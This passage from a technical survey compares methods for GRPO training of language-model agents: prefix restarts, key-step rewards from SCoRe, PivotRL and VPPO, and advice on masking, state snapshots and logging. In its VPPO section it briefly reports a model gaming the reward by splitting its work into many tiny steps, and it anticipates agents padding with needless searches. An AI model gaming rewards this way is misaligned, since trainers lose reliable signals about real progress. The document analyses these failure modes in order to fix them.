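On hard tasks, it still matters whether the prefix is sound. Wang and colleagues continued failed runs from three successively later points, and the success rate fell from 40% to 26% to 13%. At the latest point, every rollout failed in 62% of groups, compared with 4% when the prefix came from a successful run on the same problems. A failed prefix is a reasonable handicap for an agent that usually solves the task, but it mostly wastes rollouts for an agent that is struggling. It may also work less well in environments where mistakes have lasting effects, since an agent may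 not be able to restore a deleted file the way it can retract a false claim about averages. The SWE-bench runs used both directions, so we can't tell from them how much the handicaps contributed.

The 1.13× figure also understates how much head starts can help. Prefix Sampling takes them from the agent's own successful rollouts, so it can't provide one when all eight rollouts fail, which is when a head start should help most.

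### AdaPrefix-GRPO: head starts for problems the model never solves

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) tests that case. Its method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, takes prefixes from reference solutions to hard mathematics problems, so it can help on a problem that the model has never solved. It also targets a 50% pass rate, but uses one controller for the whole training set.

Every ten steps the controller compares the recent pass rate $\kappa_t$ with the target and adjusts the share of the solution that it reveals, $\rho_t$, by drawing a straight line through its last two measurements:

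$$\rho_{t+1}=\rho_t+(0.5-\kappa_t)\,\frac{\rho_t-\rho_{t-1}}{\kappa_t-\kappa_{t-1}} .$$

If revealing 60% of each solution gave a pass rate of 0.62, and revealing 55% gave 0.57, a line through those two points would reach a pass rate of 0.5 at 48%. The controller limits each change to five percentage points, so it would move to 50%. Before training, four rollouts per problem give a rough measure of difficulty. Harder problems then get up to 15 percentage points more of the solution, and easier ones up to 15 points less. Over the last fifth of training, an upper limit on prefix length falls to zero, so that the model practises whole problems again.

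| | Prefix Sampling | AdaPrefix-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prefixes | The agent's own runs | Reference solutions |
| Controllers | One for each kind of unbalanced group | One for all problems, with fixed offsets |
| Problems with no successes | Discarded | Given a longer prefix |
| Problems that become easy | Given a failed prefix | Given a shorter prefix or none |
| End of training | No change | Prefixes shrink to zero |

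After training with head starts, Qwen3-1.7B solved 48.2% of held-out problems without any prefix, compared with 30.1% after plain GRPO. Both used the same training compute, not counting calibration before training. Head starts alone therefore brought a large gain on problems like these. The untrained model could solve only a third of them, even in 16 attempts.

Adjusting the prefixes during training accounted for most of that gain. Prefix lengths chosen once at the start gave 35.9%, and a fixed schedule that shortened all prefixes together gave 36.8%. The shared controller gave 45.3% without the offsets for difficulty and 48.2% with them. The exact target mattered less. Targets of 37.5%, 50% and 62.5% gave results within the margin of error of each other, and even a poor target of 12.5% gave 41.9%, better than any fixed schedule tested. Most of these variants were trained only once, and all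 the tests were on mathematics, where the pass rate almost always rises with the length of the prefix. Agent tasks may not follow this pattern, as the Pac-Man agent showed.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Run groups of the intended size from the full-task start. If most are mixed, ordinary training already has a signal, and restarts may not be worth the added complexity.
2. If most groups fail but the agent sometimes succeeds, save its recent successful runs and cut them at random. This is the cheapest rule and gave most of VSR's gain on BabyAI. Discard old prefixes as the agent improves. Add an uncertainty score only if it predicts measured pass rates.
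3. If the agent never succeeds, obtain a successful run from a reference solution or a stronger model. Slide the start backwards, or use a controller with a target near 50%. If difficulty jumps between neighbouring steps, measure the pass rate at each candidate cut instead of relying on its position.
4. If most groups succeed, remove the head starts. Try failed prefixes if the agent can undo its mistakes.
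5. Use the first-error rule if training includes a key-step reward, because that reward needs a known decision to score. Check first that some continuations from the chosen prefix succeed.

The restarted groups then show whether the cut is in the right place.

| Pattern in restarted groups | Likely cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all rollouts succeed, and continuations are very short | The cut is too late | Cut earlier |
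| Nearly all fail, about as often as from the full task | The cut is too early | Cut later on a successful run |
| Nearly all fail, and later cuts do worse | The prefix contains an error | Cut before the error |
| The average is near 50%, but many groups are uniform | Prefixes differ widely in difficulty | Set the cut separately for each task |

When every attempt in a group fails, the restart point may be too early, or it may come after a mistake. You can usually tell which by sampling again from one or two steps later in the same run. The pass rate should rise if the prefix is sound, because less work remains, but it will usually stay low or fall if the prefix already contains a serious error.

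## Rewarding the key step

A key-step reward lets GRPO learn even from a restarted group in which every rollout fails. The trainer must define a good decision at the key step to set this reward, and the agent will learn whatever that definition rewards.

### SCoRe's reward

SCoRe restarts 16 rollouts just before the student's first error. Each rollout earns

$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{final}} & \text{if the final answer is correct,}\\ 0.5 & \text{if it is wrong, but the key step matches the teacher's correction,}\\ 0.1 & \text{if it is wrong, but the key step is well formed and avoids the original error,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

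Lyu and colleagues chose 0.5 after trying 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on 2,000 mathematics samples. They describe $R_{\text{final}}$ as large but give no number, so the examples below set it to 1.

A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judges whether two steps mean the same thing. Lyu and colleagues argue that such comparisons are reliable because each action is a piece of code with an output. That is plausible in mathematics, where two programs that print the same angle are easy to match. Search queries are harder to compare. In the Gossett example, the teacher's correction might be a search across all his notable roles. If the student searched for his Academy Award instead, that would be at least as good, since he won it for playing Foley, but the judge could reasonably call the two queries different. If the rollout then failed for another reason, it would earn 0.1 instead of 0.5. The judge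 is also the same model as one of the students, so it may miss the same errors that student misses.

### What the reward becomes inside a group

GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so the raw values 0.5 and 0.1 mean little on their own. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, two match the teacher but fail, three avoid the error in some other way but fail, and two repeat the error. The rewards have a mean of 0.2875 and a standard deviation of 0.330. In a second group of eight, no rollout succeeds, three match the teacher, three avoid the error in some other way, and two repeat it. The mean is 0.225 and the standard deviation is 0.217.

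| Rollout | Reward | Advantage with one success | Same group, final reward only | Advantage with no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 1 | +2.16 | +2.65 | – |
| Matches the teacher, then fails | 0.5 | +0.64 | −0.38 | +1.27 |
| Avoids the error another way, then fails | 0.1 | −0.57 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Repeats the error | 0 | −0.87 | −0.38 | −1.04 |

With the final reward alone, every advantage in the second group would be zero. With the key-step reward, a rollout that matches the teacher gets an advantage of +1.27, nearly the same as the +1.29 that a success gets under the final reward when three of eight rollouts succeed. On a task that the student never solves, GRPO therefore trains it only to match the teacher, and does so about as strongly as it would otherwise reinforce success. Raising $R_{\text{final}}$ would change nothing on such a task, because no rollout earns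 it.

Rollouts that earn the 0.1 reward by avoiding the error in their own way get a negative advantage in both groups, so training makes them less probable, though it penalizes them less than rollouts that repeat the error. They get a positive advantage only when few or no rollouts do better. If four rollouts earn 0.1 and four earn 0, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for four successes and four failures. Without the division by the standard deviation, they would be +0.05 and −0.05.

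Rewarding the key step doesn't help if the student almost never writes the teacher's step. If the student writes it once in a hundred attempts, only 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a match. SCoRe's imitation training on corrected runs makes matches more likely, and the method probably depends on this training for hard tasks.

### When the reward prefers the worse step

The key-step reward can also reverse the ranking of two steps. Suppose the teacher's step leads to success 30% of the time and a different, well-formed step does so 60% of the time. Their average rewards are

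$$0.3\times1+0.7\times0.5=0.65\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\times1+0.4\times0.1=0.64 .$$

The teacher's step earns slightly more, although it succeeds half as often. In general, if the teacher's step succeeds with probability $p$, a different step must succeed with probability at least $(0.4+0.5p)/0.9$ to earn as much. Repeating this calculation for the other two values Lyu and colleagues tried shows how much the choice matters.

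| Reward for a match | Pass rate needed to equal a teacher's step that never succeeds | Pass rate needed to equal one that succeeds 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 77% |

A larger final reward reduces the distortion. With $R_{\text{final}}=2$ and 0.5 for a match, the 61% in the table falls to 45%, and the step that succeeds 60% of the time has a clearly higher expected reward than the matching step. SCoRe's rule of giving the bonus only after a failure also helps. If, regardless of the outcome, every match earned an extra 0.5 and every other well-formed step an extra 0.1, a different step would need a pass rate of 70%, rather than 61%, to equal the matching step's expected reward.

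A reversal can occur only if the teacher's step is clearly worse than an available alternative, and a 72-billion-parameter teacher that knows the answer may not take many such steps. But a teacher that knows the answer can leak it into the correction, as in the Deep Purple question. Rewarding the student for matching that correction encourages it to guess the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame whenever a question asks about a band's award.

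A trainer can group the rollouts in the training logs by whether they matched the teacher or took another well-formed step, then compare the two groups' pass rates. If the second group passes more often, the bonus is working against the final reward and should be smaller.

### Why potential-based shaping does not solve this

There is a known way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that it works for rewards of the form

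$$F(s_i,s_{i+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i),$$

where the *potential* $\Phi$ is any function of the state, such as a rough estimate of the chance of success. This is called *potential-based shaping*. With $\gamma=1$ and a potential of zero once the run is over, the extra rewards from step $k$ onwards cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{H}\big[\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\big]=-\Phi(s_k).$$

Every rollout from the same restart point gets the same total bonus, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of bonus makes the wrong policy best in some environment.

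SCoRe's bonus is not potential-based, so a rollout that matches the teacher keeps the 0.5 even if it fails. A potential-based version would set the potential to 0.5 after a step that matches the teacher and to 0 elsewhere. The agent would then gain 0.5 at the key step and lose it later, whatever the outcome. The two steps in the example would average 0.3 and 0.6, which is the correct order.

Because of this guarantee, shaping doesn't help GRPO when all eight rollouts fail: the shaped totals are all equal, so the group is again uniform. The bonus can make rewards differ within such a group only because it lacks the guarantee. PPO could make better use of shaping, because a critic-based advantage with $\lambda$ below 1 can credit the rise in potential at step 5 before the later drop cancels it.

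SCoRe gives its bonus in every group. With GRPO, a reasonable compromise would be to give the bonus only when every rollout in the group fails. If a step succeeds 60% of the time, eight rollouts that all take it would all fail in fewer than one group in a thousand, so the bonus would seldom favor the teacher's step over it.

One method for agents does claim the guarantee. In OPRL, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, a second model learns to prefer successful trajectories to failed ones. Each step's reward is proportional to

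$$\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the second model. If its training reaches the optimum, the rewards along a trajectory add up to the trajectory's true value plus a constant, so they favor the same policies as the final reward. The proof concerns that sum. OPRL's update credits each step with its own normalised reward and leaves out the rewards of later steps, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the algorithm that the paper tests.

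### How far the credit spreads

SCoRe's bonus rewards one decision, but GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Lyu and colleagues describe no rule that limits the bonus to the key step. In the group without successes, a search agent that matches the teacher at step 5, misreads the results at step 6 and answers wrongly at step 8 would get an advantage of +1.27 on each of steps 5 to 8 under standard GRPO. If the steps are equally long, three-quarters of the reinforced tokens did not help earn the bonus, and some of them caused the failure. It is worth checking how the code assigns advantages before adopting the method.

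A more local version would use the combined advantage only for the tokens of the key step, and an advantage based on the final reward alone for everything after it. In the group with one success, the later steps of a rollout that matched the teacher and failed would get −0.38 instead of +0.64. In the group with no success, those steps would get 0. The bonus could still reinforce the wrong key step, but it would no longer reinforce mistakes made afterwards.

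Lyu and colleagues tested a denser alternative, in which the teacher grades every step and the reward is the share of steps judged to move towards the solution. On four benchmarks of long web searches, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 25.5% with this reward and 30.5% with SCoRe. This comparison is weak evidence about whether one well-placed bonus is better than many grades, because the alternative also reduced its grades to one number per run and lacked SCoRe's restarts and corrected training data.

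### PivotRL: rollouts of a single step

Another way to keep the credit local is to end the rollout as soon as the agent has made the decision. *PivotRL* (NVIDIA, March 2026) does this with expert runs of the kind used for supervised training. The trainer restarts from a point within one of these runs, and the policy generates only the next step (a "turn" in the paper). A verifier gives that step a reward of 1 or 0, and GRPO compares the rewards. The agent never completes a task during this training, so there is no final reward.

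The simplest version picks steps at random and rewards only an exact copy of the expert's action. On $\tau^2$-Bench, where an agent handles customer requests with tools, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 57.34% with this method and 58.44% with ordinary supervised training on the same data. *PivotRL* attributes the poor result to two causes. Exact matching rejects good actions that are worded differently, and 71% of randomly chosen steps from $\tau^2$-Bench and SWE-bench gave no learning signal because the sampled actions all passed or all failed.

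PivotRL therefore changes both the choice of steps and the reward.

1. Before training, a frozen copy of the starting policy writes several actions at each step in the expert runs. The trainer keeps a step only if some of these actions pass and others fail, and if the average reward is below a set limit. The paper calls these steps *pivots*.
2. The verifier accepts any action that does the same job as the expert's. For terminal commands, it checks the format, measures the similarity of the text, and asks a language model whether the two commands are interchangeable.

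A theorem in the paper shows what the broader reward does. Suppose the starting policy gives acceptable actions a total probability of $\rho$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from that policy, the best new policy gives them

$$q=\frac{\rho\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-\rho)+\rho\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

and leaves the relative probabilities within the acceptable set, and within the rest, unchanged. Suppose the agent makes one good search with probability 15% and another with probability 5%, and $\beta=1$. If the verifier accepts both, they rise to 30% and 10%. If it accepts only the second, because the expert happened to use it, that one rises to 13% and the first falls from 15% to 14%. Exact matching therefore suppresses a good action that the agent already preferred. SCoRe's judge would do the same whenever it failed to recognise an equivalent step.

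The paper's ablation on $\tau^2$-Bench gives the best score during training for each version.

| Version | Steps | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PivotRL | Pivots | Equivalent actions | 63.81% |
| No filter | Random | Equivalent actions | 59.68% |
| Neither change | Random | Exact match | 57.34% |
| Supervised training | All | – | 58.44% |

The paper presents the 57.34% run as the removal of the broader reward, but that run also lacks the filter. Accepting equivalent actions therefore appears to have added 2.3 points on random steps, and filtering another 4.1. No run combined pivots with exact matching. The larger gain from filtering agrees with the earlier finding that a starting point is useful only if its rewards vary.

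Across four kinds of task, each with its own training run, PivotRL beat supervised training on the same data in three.

| Benchmark | Before training | Supervised training | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau^2$-Bench | 44.35% | 58.44% | 63.81% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 5.42% | 13.75% | 20.00% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 2.50% | 1.50% | 11.30% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 19.07% | 37.40% | 32.67% |

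The exception, SWE-bench, had a much cruder verifier, which checked only the name of the tool. An edit to the wrong file got the same reward as an edit to the right one if the expert had also made an edit at that point. Supervised training on the same runs could also teach the model which arguments to give the tool. This difference probably explains much of the gap, but the paper didn't test a stricter verifier.

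PivotRL also harmed the model's other abilities far less than supervised training did. On eight benchmarks unrelated to the agent tasks, supervised training lowered scores by an average of 9.83 points, while PivotRL raised them by 0.21. After training on terminal tasks, the model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell from 86.04% to 21.56% with supervised training, but only to 82.92% with PivotRL. For a trainer who needs to preserve a model's general abilities, this may matter more than the gains on the agent tasks.

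On SWE-bench, PivotRL reached 32.67% after about 133,000 generated steps. Full reinforcement learning, which trains on complete runs with a reward for passing the tests, needed about 542,000 steps to reach the same score. With the same number of machines, it also took about 5.5 times as long. But 32.67% was PivotRL's best score, so the comparison does not show which method would do better with more training.

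The count also leaves out the actions sampled for filtering. PivotRL kept 87,718 steps for SWE-bench, and showing that a step has mixed results takes at least two sampled actions, so filtering took at least 175,000. Far fewer steps could have been filtered, since the 130 updates used only 8,320 starting points. PivotRL also needed another model to generate the expert runs, which full reinforcement learning does not require.

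NVIDIA also used PivotRL to train Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. During the training stage that included PivotRL, the model's score rose from 12.87% to 61.33% on SWE-bench Verified and from 48% to 64% on $\tau^2$-Bench. The method is therefore practical at a large scale, but its contribution to these gains is unclear because the same stage included other reinforcement learning for reasoning and conversation.

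PivotRL also has the ranking problem. An acceptable step earns 1 even if the policy can rarely finish the task from there, and a better step that the verifier doesn't recognise earns 0. The problem is worse than in SCoRe in one respect, because SCoRe's final reward can partly correct a bad key-step reward, while PivotRL relies entirely on its verifier.

### VPPO: keeping credit for the part before the error

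SCoRe and PivotRL both reward a decision after a restart. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual starting point and changes how failed runs are graded. Its method, VPPO, samples complete solutions to mathematics problems and finds the first error in each failed one. It gives some credit to the tokens before the error and penalizes the error and everything after it.

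VPPO assigns a value of 1 to every token of a correct solution. In a failed solution, it assigns $\alpha=0.5$ to each token before the first error and 0 from the error onwards. It then averages these values within each solution, averages the results over the group, and subtracts this group average from every token's value, without dividing by the standard deviation.

Suppose every failed solution in a group of eight goes wrong exactly halfway. Each failed solution then has an average value of 0.25, and the advantages are as follows.

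| Successes in the group | Successful solutions | Failed solutions, before the error | Failed solutions, from the error on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | +0.56 | +0.06 | −0.44 |
| 6 | +0.19 | −0.31 | −0.81 |

If two of eight solutions succeed, GRPO gives every token of a failed solution an advantage of −0.58, including those in the sound first half. VPPO gives that half a small positive advantage, and it still provides a training signal when all eight solutions fail. When most solutions succeed, however, VPPO also gives the sound half a negative advantage. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that replacing these negative values with zero worked better for an instruction-tuned model.

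VPPO locates the error with a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. The first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the error. On 1,700 failed solutions with known errors, this method identified the right step 63.2% of the time, an earlier step 25.0% of the time and a later one 7.3%. Choosing too early a step does little harm because it only withholds credit from some sound steps, but choosing too late a step rewards the mistake.

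There is good reason to give failed solutions some credit. In a sample of 3,000, 88% contained at least one correct step, and on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. On eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, 32 full attempts all failed, but the model succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. However, this comparison favors the continuations because the model made 32 of them from each failed attempt, which could mean over a thousand tries at a problem instead of 32.

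The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. RTS, an earlier method, also rewards a failed solution according to the share of its steps before the first error, but it gives the whole solution a single reward.

| Model | GRPO | RTS | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 42.9% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

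VPPO's gains over GRPO are small but consistent, at 1.4 to 1.9 points, and the process reward model adds only about 10% to the time per update. Comparing VPPO with RTS is relevant to SCoRe's possible weakness. VPPO and RTS both use the position of the first error, but RTS did worse than GRPO on the two base models, which suggests that spreading one reward over the whole solution wastes much of that information. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two methods also differ in how they normalise rewards and in the size of their rewards.

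Liu, Yu and colleagues also prove that this kind of reward can make learning exponentially faster. Their model is a tree with two choices at each of $H$ steps and a single correct path. With a final reward alone, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as $2^H/H$, because the untrained policy finds the path once in $2^H$ attempts. With credit for the correct part of each attempt, it grows roughly in proportion to $H$, because the policy can learn the choices one at a time, in order. The proof assumes that the step where an attempt leaves the correct path is always identified correctly, which a detector with 63% accuracy cannot do.

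The method also failed unexpectedly during training, because the model numbers its own steps and learned to split its work into many tiny ones. Splitting a large step that contained an error moved the sound part of that step into the rewarded section. The number of steps rose sharply, and answers became long-winded. Liu, Yu and colleagues fixed this by withholding the reward from the last part of the sound section, and got the best results when that part was as long as the question. An agent's steps have firmer boundaries because each ends in an action, but an agent could still learn to make harmless extra searches before a difficult decision.

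VPPO can also give a higher average reward to a step that leads to success less often. A step that looks correct and leads to success 30% of the time earns an average of 0.65. Another step that leads to success 60% of the time earns an average of only 0.60 if the detector marks it as the first error whenever the run fails. Unusual but effective steps are therefore at risk under VPPO, as they are under SCoRe.

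In the search example, VPPO would preserve the four steps that identified Gossett and make the television-only search less probable. But it would also penalise the three reasonable steps that followed, and it wouldn't indicate what the agent should search for instead. SCoRe's key-step reward does indicate this, but its restart gives no credit to the first four steps. The two rules could be combined by applying VPPO's to full rollouts and SCoRe's to restarted ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest a related idea for future work: storing the sound parts of failed solutions and starting new rollouts from them.

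## Running restarts in GRPO-style training

To run prefix restarts, a GRPO trainer needs a store of prefixes, a way to return the environment to the point where a prefix ends, and a mask that keeps the prefix out of the loss. The clipped objective stays the same. Mistakes in these parts rarely stop a training run. They usually make the agent learn slowly or learn the wrong thing, so whoever runs the training has to look for them.

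### One update from start to finish

```
groups = []
for task in sampled_tasks:
    groups.add(G rollouts from the full-task start)
for prefix in draw(prefix_store):
    copies = restore(prefix, G)            # environment and transcript
    if any copy fails its check: skip this prefix
    groups.add(G continuations, one from each copy)

for group in groups:
    R = reward of each rollout             # final reward, plus any key-step reward
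    if all R are equal: drop the group
    A = (R - mean(R)) / (std(R) + delta)   # statistics from this group only
    mask = 1 on tokens the current policy wrote in this rollout,
           0 on the prefix and on all observations

run the clipped GRPO update on the remaining groups
add new runs to prefix_store and remove old ones
```

If three of eight search runs restarted after step 4 succeed, those three each get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five each get −0.77. These advantages apply only to the thoughts and actions in steps 5 to 8. The GRPO objective also divides by the rollout's length, which should count only trained tokens. If the code counts a 2,000-token prefix along with a 2,000-token continuation, it halves the gradient from every restarted rollout.

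Full-task groups belong in the batch because restarts alone give the agent no practice at reaching the restart point. The mixture can change as the agent improves. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that operate phone and computer screens. For tasks the agent sometimes solves, it starts the agent partway along an expert's run and shifts that starting point during training. On MobileGym, a simulated phone, the share of full-task training grew from 32% to 82% during the main run. A simpler version without the warm-up stage reached 58.4% success on the training tasks after 25,000 environment steps, while plain GRPO needed 71,500 steps to pass that level.

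### Restoring the agent's state

| Method | What the trainer stores | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | Text | Earlier actions changed nothing outside the transcript | Files, logins and running programs are missing |
| Repeating the recorded actions | Text | Tools give the same results again | Long prefixes take time, and results can drift |
| Snapshot | Disk contents, sometimes memory too | The relevant state is inside the sandbox | Needs special infrastructure and more storage |

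The transcript is enough for the search question because a search changes nothing that later steps depend on. For a coding agent, it usually isn't enough. If step 3 installed a library and the restart supplies only text, the next command fails because the library is missing, and GRPO penalises the command for that failure. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises several earlier branching methods for leaving coding environments inconsistent with the transcript in this way.

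Prefix Sampling, the method that steers groups towards a 50% pass rate, repeats the recorded actions. Zhu and colleagues run the saved responses through the same parser and executor that handle new ones, which rebuilds the files, tool outputs and conversation. They store only text, at most about 16 MiB in their largest run. The model doesn't have to generate the prefix again, but the tools still have to run. Average training step time fell by 12% with the 14-billion-parameter model, from 1,597 to 1,405 seconds, and by 9% with the 32-billion-parameter model, from 2,353 to 2,146 seconds.

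Each step also produced more groups with mixed rewards, 36.7 instead of 25.9 for the smaller model and 39.8 instead of 30.9 for the larger. The time per usable group therefore fell further, from about 62 to 38 seconds for the smaller model and from about 76 to 54 seconds for the larger.

When the interface is slow, restoring a snapshot can be faster than repeating actions. Chai and colleagues measured 15.7 seconds to repeat ten steps on MobileGym and 2.97 seconds to restore a snapshot. On CUA-Gym-Hub, a set of computer tasks, the figures were 11.3 and 3.21 seconds. If replay time is proportional to the number of steps, a snapshot is faster for any prefix longer than two or three steps. A group of eight rollouts needs eight separate copies of the environment, which multiplies the difference.

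A snapshot has to cover everything the agent's next action depends on. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes how partial snapshots fail. Resetting a repository with Git restores the files but leaves running programs in their later state. Restoring only the programs leaves them working on files that changed after the snapshot.

SPROUT saves the whole disk of a small virtual machine after every turn, along with the matching transcript. Each save records only the blocks that changed, so frequent saves add little overhead. SPROUT doesn't save the contents of memory, so Liu and colleagues forbid background processes and require every tool call to finish before the turn ends. This rules out tasks where the agent must keep a server or a debugger running. Chai and colleagues need the memory of a live browser, so they save running processes as well. Their restored copies still lose open network connections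 and have to reconnect.

Several systems from September 2026 address the remaining gaps. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) separates each environment's mutable state from the application processes, so many environments can share running applications and branch without restarting them. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to remote services, including ones that offer no way to save their state. Its rollback keeps the agent's context, including the failed attempts. This may help a deployed agent, but a GRPO restart must also rewind the transcript, or the continuations will depend on attempts that aren't in the prefix.

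Saving state adds little time, relative to the whole rollout, when rollouts are long. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, measured 42 milliseconds per snapshot on WebShop, 138 on ALFWorld and 1,920 on SWE-bench. A SWE-bench rollout took 182 seconds on average, and snapshots added only about 4% to that.

### When websites, clocks and tools change

Suppose the trainer repeats the first four searches a month later, and the search engine no longer returns the review that names Gossett. Step 4 in the recorded prefix still checks which Gossett this is, although the new results don't mention him, and the pass rate measured last month no longer applies. Showing the agent the old results avoids this for a search task, because the old text contains everything the agent needs. For a coding task, showing old results would be worse, because the transcript would describe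 files that the restored environment doesn't have.

Restarting from a prefix saved days earlier can cause less obvious faults. A saved login may have expired, and an instruction to book a table for tomorrow now refers to a different day. Build tools that compare file times may rebuild everything or nothing. Actions with outside effects are the most serious case. Repeating a prefix that sent an email sends it again, and restoring a snapshot doesn't unsend it. Training should use stand-ins for email and other services with outside effects.

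If each repeated tool call has a 2% chance of returning a different result, a ten-step prefix is restored correctly 82% of the time, but all eight copies in a group are restored correctly only 20% of the time. When the copies differ, GRPO compares rollouts that began in different situations and attributes the difference in reward to the agent's actions. Zhu and colleagues saw no restoration failures in their coding runs, but warn that tools with random results could behave differently in other systems.

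The easiest protection is to save every observation in the prefix and compare it with the one produced on replay, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. With snapshots, the trainer can run a read-only command in each copy and compare the outputs. Chai and colleagues compare screens and task scores before and after restoration, but note that a match doesn't prove the states are identical. Each copy that passes its check still needs its own random seed.

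### What happens without the mask

All eight rollouts in a restarted group contain the same prefix, and their advantages add up to zero. Their effects on the prefix therefore cancel on the first gradient step if every token in the batch has equal weight. Dividing by length gives each token in a shorter rollout more weight, so the effects generally don't cancel when the rollouts differ in length.

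For example, a group that starts from a 2,000-token prefix might have two successes and six failures, with advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 respectively. The code has no mask, so it divides by each run's full length, including the prefix.

| Total length of each rollout | Net push on each prefix token |
|---|---|
| Successes 3,000 tokens, failures 5,000 | +0.00046 |
| Successes 5,000 tokens, failures 3,000 | −0.00046 |

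For comparison, a token in the continuation of a short success gets a push of +0.00058. The prefix therefore gets 80% as much credit as the actions that led to success if the failures ran longer than the successes, or the same amount of blame if they ran shorter, and only these lengths decide which. Training makes a good prefix less likely whenever the agent tends to give up early.

Some methods deliberately train on part of the prefix. When both of its full attempts fail and a branch then succeeds, SPROUT trains on the whole history of the first successful branch. For later successful branches, it leaves out the part they share with the first (see the section on carrying the gain back to the start of the task).

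### Normalising an easy and a hard prefix together

Suppose seven of eight continuations succeed from an easy prefix, and one of eight succeeds from a hard one.

| | Easy prefix, success | Easy prefix, failure | Hard prefix, success | Hard prefix, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each prefix normalised separately | +0.38 | −2.65 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Both normalised together | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

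Normalising each prefix's rollouts separately gives the unusual outcomes the most weight. The one success from the hard prefix is the most useful of the sixteen rollouts, but joint normalisation gives it no more credit than a routine success from the easy prefix. Joint normalisation also gives the seven ordinary failures from the hard prefix almost three times as much blame as separate normalisation would, because the trainer chose a hard starting point for them. If the prefix tokens are also left unmasked, each token of the easy prefix gets a total advantage of +6 and each token of the hard one gets −6, before any division by length.

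With the mask in place, a shared mean mostly adds noise and little bias, since the starting point doesn't depend on the action. He and colleagues prove how much. If $K$ rollouts share an intermediate state instead of only the start of the task, the variance of the advantage falls by

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,\mathrm{Var}[V(s)],$$

where each advantage is the rollout's reward minus the mean of the other $K-1$, and $V(s)$ is the pass rate from the state. If half of all runs reach a state with a pass rate of 7/8 and half reach one with a pass rate of 1/8, groups of eight have an advantage variance of 0.125 with separate baselines and 0.286 with a shared one.

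Using a joint mean can also make the trainer learn from groups that carry no useful signal. If all eight continuations from one prefix succeed and all eight from another fail, separate normalisation gives every continuation an advantage of zero, and the trainer drops both groups. Joint normalisation gives the successes +1 and the failures −1, so the update reinforces whatever wording the successful continuations happened to use.

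SPROUT does normalise rewards jointly when at least one full attempt at a task succeeds. Each task gets two full attempts and three branches from each, and all eight rewards then share a mean and standard deviation. Branches from a poor state are therefore compared with branches from a good one. SPROUT still trained well overall, but Liu and colleagues don't compare joint normalisation with separate baselines.

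Dividing by the standard deviation is a separate choice. It produces the ±2.65 in the table, so one rollout in an unbalanced group can dominate the update. Without the division, the same rollouts would get ±0.875.

### What to log

The trainer should record every measurement separately for full-task and restarted groups. If half of the groups attempt the full task with a pass rate of 10% and the other half restart with a pass rate of 50%, the combined pass rate is 30% before the agent has learned anything.

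| Measurement | Sign of a fault | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repeated observations that match the saved ones | Falls over days or weeks | Websites or services have changed |
| Tool errors at the first step after a restart | More frequent than at that step in the original runs | Files, logins or processes are missing |
| Pass rates of two groups from the same prefix and policy | Differ more than chance allows | The copies are in different states |
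| Number of trained tokens in a restarted rollout | Rises with the length of the prefix | The mask is missing or misplaced |
| Ratio $r_t$ before the first gradient step | Differs from 1 on trained tokens | The text splits into tokens differently, or the stored probabilities come from another model |
| Average advantage for each prefix | Not zero | Several prefixes share one mean |
| Pass rate from the full-task start | Flat while the restarted pass rate rises | The agent is improving only after the prefix |

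Comparing two groups requires many prefixes, because at a true pass rate of 50%, two groups of eight differ by four or more successes about 8% of the time by chance. A direct test of the mask is to set it to zero for every continuation token in a restarted group and check that the policy gradient is exactly zero.

### GiGPO: comparing actions at repeated states

Some environments bring rollouts back to the same state without any restart. Eight agents looking for the same shoes will often see the same page of results, and one agent may return to it several times. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences as free comparison groups. Their method, GiGPO, finds identical states after the rollouts finish, collects the actions the agents took there, and compares the rewards that followed. The advantage of a step is

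$$A=\hat A_j+\omega\,\frac{Y_t-\mathrm{mean}(Y)}{F},$$

where $\hat A_j$ is the usual GRPO advantage of the run, $Y_t$ is the discounted reward from that step onwards, and the mean covers all visits to the same state. $F$ is either the standard deviation of those rewards or 1, and Feng and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1.

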